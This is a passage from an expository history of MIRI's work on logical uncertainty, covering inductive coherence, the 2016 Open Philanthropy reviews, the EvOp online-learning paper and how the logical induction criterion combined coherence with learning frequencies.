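Let E be any program that prints a quickly computable sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, .... Suppose E is 30 bits long. Each random string then has a 1 in 2^30 chance of starting with E. Stage 30 has 2^30 draws, so the chance that at least one starts with E is about 63%. By stage 33 it is above 99.9%. Stage n also runs each program for 2^n steps, which is eventually more than E needs to print φ_n.

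M∗ discards E's list only if it conflicts with lists that M∗ has already accepted. Since E prints only theorems, any lists that conflict with it are inconsistent with T. With high probability, only a limited number of programs come before E, and each inconsistency among them has a finite proof. From some stage on, Con_n finds all of them. M∗ then accepts E's whole list, including φ_n, so M∗_n(φ_n) converges to 1.

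How soon this happens depends on how long it takes to expose the false lists that come before E. The length of the proof of φ_n does not matter, because M∗ does not need to find it.

The third condition follows from this result. If exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true for every n, then some program prints the theorems that state this, and M∗ eventually accepts them. For each of the three sentences, M∗ also accepts either the sentence or its negation. Con_n rules out short contradictions, so the final collection contains exactly one of the three, and their probabilities sum to 1.

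For the second condition, suppose each φ_n implies the next. In any complete consistent theory, the sentences either are all false or become true at some point and stay true. For each possible switching point, a program can print the correct list of sentences and negations, and M∗ eventually accepts that list whenever the theory it is approximating has that switching point. M∗_n(φ_n) therefore converges to the probability that the sentences ever become true. Garrabrant posted the first version of the proof in August 2015, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, and credited it mainly to Fallenstein.

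M∗ is far too slow to be practical. Stage n uses 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ bits, or 4ⁿ bits in all, so a naive enumeration has 2^(4ⁿ) cases, which is 65,536 at n = 2, about 1.8 × 10^19 at n = 3 and about 10^77 at n = 4. Even at stage 3, each random program has only 8 bits and 8 steps, which is hardly enough to print a sentence. Estimating the probabilities from a sample of runs would avoid this enumeration, but Con_n would still have to search through all proofs of length up to 2ⁿ, and their number also grows doubly exponentially.

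### The digits of π

Inductive coherence does not solve the problem of the far digits of π. Digit number 10ⁿ has exactly one value from 0 to 9, so M's probabilities for the ten possible values must sum to 1 in the limit. But the three conditions don't require each probability to converge to 1/10. A probability of 1 for the digit 7 and 0 for the others would give the same sum.

M∗'s probabilities depend partly on arbitrary features of the programming language. Suppose the program that prints "the digit is a 7" is three bits shorter than the programs for the other nine digits. M∗ will draw it eight times as often as each of the others. If only these ten programs mattered, the 7 would come up first with probability 8/17, or about 47%, and the earlier digits of π would not correct this bias.

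In *The Two Update Problem Part 3*, Demski explains that the prior "does not learn well" because programs that list sentences can avoid judging a sentence by leaving it out. A program that makes a single claim about one far digit has made no earlier predictions that could count against it.

In their conclusion, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a series of computations that output 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no polynomial-time method predicts better than always answering 1/10. They concede that they see no reason to expect an inductively coherent scheme to settle on 1/10. They cite the Benford paper for programs that can do this, but say it is not yet clear how to reconcile the two approaches.

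### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, commissioned reviews of MIRI's work while considering whether to fund it. Open Philanthropy found the work especially hard to evaluate and eventually recommended a $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. Two external reviewers and one internal reviewer assessed *Inductive Coherence*, and their comments appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). None reported an error in the mathematics, but all three doubted the paper's significance. Soares had predicted that most external reviewers would call the paper correct and fairly well written but would be unsure what problem it solved.

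The first external reviewer asked why these three conditions were the right ones, and in particular saw no reason to care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The paper does give a mathematical reason, since the result about mutually exclusive claims uses such sequences. But it does not show that a reasoner who violates the conditions would suffer for it. The usual way to show this is a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept and be certain to lose money on. In February 2016, Demski had already noted in *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* that no such argument yet justified the property. Soares's published comments do not answer this objection.

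Both external reviewers objected to the running time. The first noted that M∗ takes doubly exponential time and guessed that any other scheme would be similarly slow. In August 2015, Garrabrant had raised a related question, which the paper does not discuss, about how quickly an inductively coherent program could get through its stages. Soares replied to the reviewers that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning, such as Solomonoff's, are not computable at all, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable" and considered that progress. He thereby answered the objection as far as the paper's aim is concerned, but conceded that nobody could use the algorithm.

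The first reviewer also suspected, correctly, that no program can decide how close M_n(φ) is to its final value. If a program could decide this, one could run M until its answer was within 1/4 of the limit, and estimate P(φ) to within 1/4 for every sentence φ. The diagonal argument against computable coherent distributions rules this out. A decision-maker who stops at some stage therefore has no general way to tell how close the current probability is to the final value. Soares did not respond to this point.

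He also did not answer two of the reviewer's other questions: whether the limiting probability of a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute means anything useful, and how to include prior beliefs. Demski describes a related difficulty in *The Two Update Problem Part 3*: with the modified prior, adding a sentence as an axiom gives different results from updating on it as evidence.

The second external reviewer wanted natural examples in which M∗ gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. Soares agreed that their absence was a weakness. He offered one example, claiming that Demski's 2012 prior gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability zero, but this is true only if the language has no spare predicate symbols. The example also concerns the limit, while the reviewer was asking about the probabilities the algorithm assigns.

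The internal reviewer doubted that the paper could help make AI systems safe. A system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is suitably uncertain about what it cannot prove. But an inductively coherent system with a fixed computing budget could be certain of something false, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The definition does allow this, because all three conditions concern limits. One could replace the first billion stages of M∗ with a program that gives every sentence probability 1, and the result would still be inductively coherent.

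The reviewer thought that studying real systems would be more productive. One example was Q-learning, a method of training AI systems by reward. It systematically overestimates how good situations are, and a later version, double Q-learning, corrects the bias. The reviewer expected good research on reasoning to look more like this.

Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community was already well placed to do it. He described MIRI's work as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and denied that it aimed at perfection. He did not dispute that the guarantee does not constrain a system with a fixed budget. He thought the main disagreement was about strategy. He was more pessimistic than the reviewers about making powerful AI systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and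 more hopeful that basic research could change how people build them.

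## How logical induction combined the two properties

In April 2016, MIRI announced that it could now obtain each of the two properties separately. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logical relations, and a second new paper showed how to learn frequencies. Soares, who wrote the announcement, said the researchers had found it "difficult to get both at once". He thought each paper was interesting, but he was excited that they had separated and formalized two notions of good reasoning. Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* doubted the paper's value and thought the difficulty of reconciling the two notions might be more interesting.

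### Why the two methods did not fit together

M∗, the algorithm from *Inductive Coherence*, accepts or discards each program's list of sentences as a whole. A program whose claims are right 90% of the time gets no credit for its accuracy, because a single exposed contradiction eliminates its list. A list can also only contain a sentence, contain its negation or omit both, so it cannot express a frequency of 30%.

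The algorithm for the Benford test tolerates individual errors, because it compares a candidate probability with the frequency of truth in a reference class. But it computes each answer separately, so nothing connects its probability for a sentence to its probability for the negation. It also learns only from sentences with a proof or refutation, while coherence constrains undecidable sentences too.

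Correcting the probabilities afterwards would not be simple. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and only the first belongs to an irreducible pattern, with probability 0.5. The Benford algorithm might give the three claims probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by the total of 0.9 makes them sum to 1, but also changes the correct 0.5 to 0.56. A good correction would require knowing which probabilities were already right, and it would have to account for each claim's logical relations with many others.

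This doesn't mean that the two goals conflict. If exactly one of three claims is true for every n, and each kind of claim is true with a stable frequency, then the three frequencies already sum to 1. MIRI reported difficulty reconciling its own methods, but nobody proved that the properties were incompatible.

### Learning frequencies when feedback is slow

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), the second paper announced in April, treats frequency learning more broadly than the Benford paper. Demski did not co-author it. It studies a program that makes a series of predictions and consults a collection of forecasters. The forecasters may give a different probability each time and may abstain, whereas an irreducible pattern has one fixed probability. However, the paper adds the assumption that the outcomes are random, so that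 each has a well-defined correct probability.

The main difficulty is that the result of a large computation arrives long after the prediction, and the delays keep growing. In the paper's example, the program predicts one coin flip once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on, and it receives each result only after making all its predictions about that coin. The best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 1/4 per prediction under squared error. A "gambler" that always predicts heads with certainty has a loss of 0 or 1 each time. But the latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most a tenth of the number of predictions, while the best forecaster's is a quarter. A second gambler that always predicts tails is ahead after every tail. Total loss therefore never reliably identifies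 the best forecaster.

One of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers doubted this example because they believed the sensible forecaster does well in expectation. The forecaster does beat any rival chosen in advance, but the paper's definition compares it with whichever rival turned out best, and one of the gamblers is always far ahead when a coin's run of predictions ends.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous compared prediction is known. A gambler then gets at most one comparison per coin and falls behind. Much like the Benford algorithm, EvOp scores each forecaster against its strongest challenger, adds a penalty for being late in the list of forecasters, and follows the one with the lowest score. If some forecaster gives the correct probabilities on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge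 to them.

This can take an extremely long time. After ten coins, EvOp has made more than 1.1 billion predictions and has at most ten usable comparisons. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". Their theorem also guarantees nothing when every forecaster is imperfect. They argue that the method should carry over to deterministic computations, but they lack a suitable definition of randomness relative to programs with limited time. The Benford paper did prove a result about deterministic sentences, so the newer paper does not fully replace it. Garrabrant and colleagues also do not expect EvOp to give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.

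Another external reviewer found a gap in the proof. The proof used an inequality that limits the chance of a large lead after a fixed number of comparisons, but the number of comparisons was random. The reviewer suggested applying the inequality to each fixed number t separately. The current text does this and adds up the resulting chances, which shrink geometrically as t grows. (A later line wrongly treats a bound as largest at m = 1, where 1/m is the smallest disagreement that counts. The bound actually grows roughly like m², but the conclusion still holds because EvOp's penalty for large m is strong enough.) The current text still assumes without proof that certain observations form a Markov chain, meaning each depends on the past only through the one before it. The reviewer expected standard results about fair games to make that assumption unnecessary.

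### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction*, published in September 2016, starts from a betting market instead of either earlier algorithm. On each day n, the market gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the probability. A deductive process, like a slow theorem prover, outputs a growing finite set of theorems, D_n.

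A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell at that day's prices, and this number must be a continuous function of the prices so far. The criterion covers only traders that produce their nth strategy in time polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing a trader's cash and shares in every world that is still plausible on day n. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible if it makes everything in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that it risks a limited amount while its possible profit grows without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

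Continuity is necessary because some sentences refer to their own prices. One example is "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* uses this fact when it combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

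### Two traders

Suppose that for each n there are three claims, exactly one of which is true, and that on infinitely many days n the market prices the nth set of claims at $0.40, $0.30 and $0.20. A trader can buy one share of each for $0.90. One share will be worth $1, so the trader gains $0.10 whichever claim is true.

At first, however, there may be plausible worlds in which all three claims are false and the trader has lost 90 cents. It therefore waits until the deductive process has ruled out those worlds before it buys again. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and after 100 rounds it has made $10. Its profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. (To make the strategy continuous, the trader can buy nothing when the prices sum to 0.95 or more and gradually increase its purchase to a full share of each as the sum falls to 0.90.)

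The trader can profit once the deductive process establishes that exactly one of the three claims is true, even if no proof ever decides any of them.

Suppose 30% of the claims in a series of decidable claims are true, in no pattern a trader could use, and the market prices each at 50 cents. A trader that sells one share of each claim gains 50 cents when the claim is false and loses 50 cents when it is true. On average it gains 20 cents per share, or $20 over 100 claims.

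This trader must also limit its risk. If it sold a share every day while the answers took longer and longer to arrive, its unsettled shares would pile up, and its loss in the worst plausible world would grow without limit. So it sells one share, waits for the answer and then sells another. It may still be unlucky at first, and ten true claims in a row would cost it $5. But if 30% of the claims it bets on are true in the long run, its average gain eventually stays above 10 cents per claim, so its total profit grows without limit while its losses stay bounded.

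Neither trader can be able to exploit the market, so its prices for the three claims must approach a sum of 1, and its prices for the claims in the series must approach 0.30. A single criterion therefore produces both properties. It also supplies the betting argument that inductive coherence lacked, because a polynomial-time trader can exploit any market that violates one of the three conditions.

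### Old results and new theorems

The main results of the earlier papers correspond to named theorems in *Logical Induction*:

| Property | Earlier result | New theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of quickly computable theorems converge to 1 | Inductive coherence | Provability Induction |
| If exactly one of k claims is true for each n, their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit | Inductive coherence | Learning Exclusive-Exhaustive Relationships |
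| Probabilities of fixed sentences converge to a coherent distribution | Inductive coherence | Convergence and Limit Coherence |
| Claims that resemble flips of a biased coin get the coin's probability | Generalized Benford test | Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies |

A logical inductor over a consistent theory T meets the original definition of inductive coherence exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues say so in a footnote and call logical induction "a much stronger notion". The only condition the table does not cover concerns sequences in which each claim implies the next. Limit Coherence implies that the final prices along such a sequence never fall, so they converge to some value q. Another theorem, Affine Coherence, implies that the price of the nth claim on day n also converges to q, because it cannot keep straying outside the range that the final prices settle into.

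The match with the generalized Benford test is looser. In the new theorem, a sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences converges to p under every permitted weighting. A permitted weighting gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers must sum to infinity. A polynomial-time program must write the rule that sets these numbers, and the rule may depend on the market's prices. The new theorem covers more sequences in one respect, because the share of true sentences need only converge to p, whereas in an irreducible pattern it must stay within a specific margin of p.

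In other respects, the new definition covers fewer patterns. It applies to sequences that a program can list in polynomial time, while the Benford test covers every irreducible pattern that a program can recognize within the time limit T(N), which can be far longer. For patterns that are quick to list, the old definition implies the new one if T(N) is long enough to compute the market's prices, because programs within that limit can then carry out all the new tests.

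Unlike the theorem about pseudorandom sequences, the Benford test also limits the predictor's own running time. One could give the traders more time, since polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition", as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. But the market would then need more time itself to account for these slower traders, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would stay within the Benford test's limit. So although the theorem is a close analogue of the generalized Benford test, it does not show that a logical inductor passes it.

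The same applies to the two questions that end the 2015 preprint, about combining the generalized test with convergence along double negations and with coherent limits. A logical inductor can supply the convergence if M(N) is the price of sentence number N on day N. All the double negations of a sentence ψ have the same final price, and the theorem Persistence of Affine Knowledge implies that M converges to that price along them. The final prices form a coherent distribution, even for sentences that ZFC cannot settle. So the answer is yes if pseudorandom sequences replace irreducible patterns and the time limit is dropped, but the theorems do not settle the questions as originally worded.

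For the original Benford sentences, the prices on the diagonal converge to 0.301 if the sentences are pseudorandom with that frequency. Their pseudorandomness is still an unproved assumption, as it was for the earlier algorithm. The examples in *Logical Induction* use far digits of π and need a similar assumption.

### What stayed weak

Like the earlier results, these theorems describe what happens eventually. The theorem Closure under Finite Perturbations shows that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are replaced on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day. The internal reviewer's objection to inductive coherence also applies to logical induction, the stronger notion.

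Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. It also can't be directed to focus on the claims that matter for a decision, such as a choice between two sorting methods. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

Demski's 2012 prior need not become certain of a general claim as every instance is confirmed. In 2013, he and Will Sawin proved that no computable approximation can become certain in this way while also meeting a weak form of coherence and avoiding certainty about unproved claims. Logical inductors are computable, coherent in the limit and never permanently certain of a claim that lacks a proof, so they cannot become certain in this way either.

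### What came from the earlier papers

In September 2016, Soares wrote for MIRI that logical inductors were "born of Scott's attempts to achieve both simultaneously". *Logical Induction* supports this account. Its list of requirements for good reasoning cites *Inductive Coherence* for approximate coherence, and the Benford and online-learning papers as two attempts to formalize learning frequencies. Scott Garrabrant had worked on all three earlier papers, and three of his four co-authors on *Logical Induction* had worked on at least one.

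The earlier papers supplied the problem more than the solution, since the criterion uses neither M∗'s lists of sentences nor the Benford algorithm's search for reference classes. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the market to work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on learning through prediction markets, and the ban on exploitation to the Dutch book arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

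One technical idea carried over from the online-learning paper. *Logical Induction* includes a deterministic version of the repeated coins, with groups of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a group depend on the same far digit of π. The fraction of true sentences keeps rising and falling, so the ordinary theorem about pseudorandom frequencies does not apply. A stronger version of the theorem tests only weightings that limit the total weight on sentences awaiting an answer, much as EvOp spaces out its comparisons. Under this version, each sentence gets a probability near 1/2, provided the digits are hard to predict. *Logical Induction* cites the online-learning paper for the reasons behind this approach.

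Demski did not co-author *Logical Induction*, which has five authors, but his earlier work influenced it. The paper says it uses the framework of his 2012 paper and notes that his algorithm already had a coherent limit. It presents its main advance as how quickly the probabilities become reasonable, often well before the deductive process reaches the relevant proofs.

Ten years later, logical induction is still a standard reference for this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions it when discussing programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If its proof search is limited, it either finds a proof within the limit or does not. The survey presents a logical inductor's prices as one way to assign probabilities to statements that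 such a program has not yet proved or refuted.
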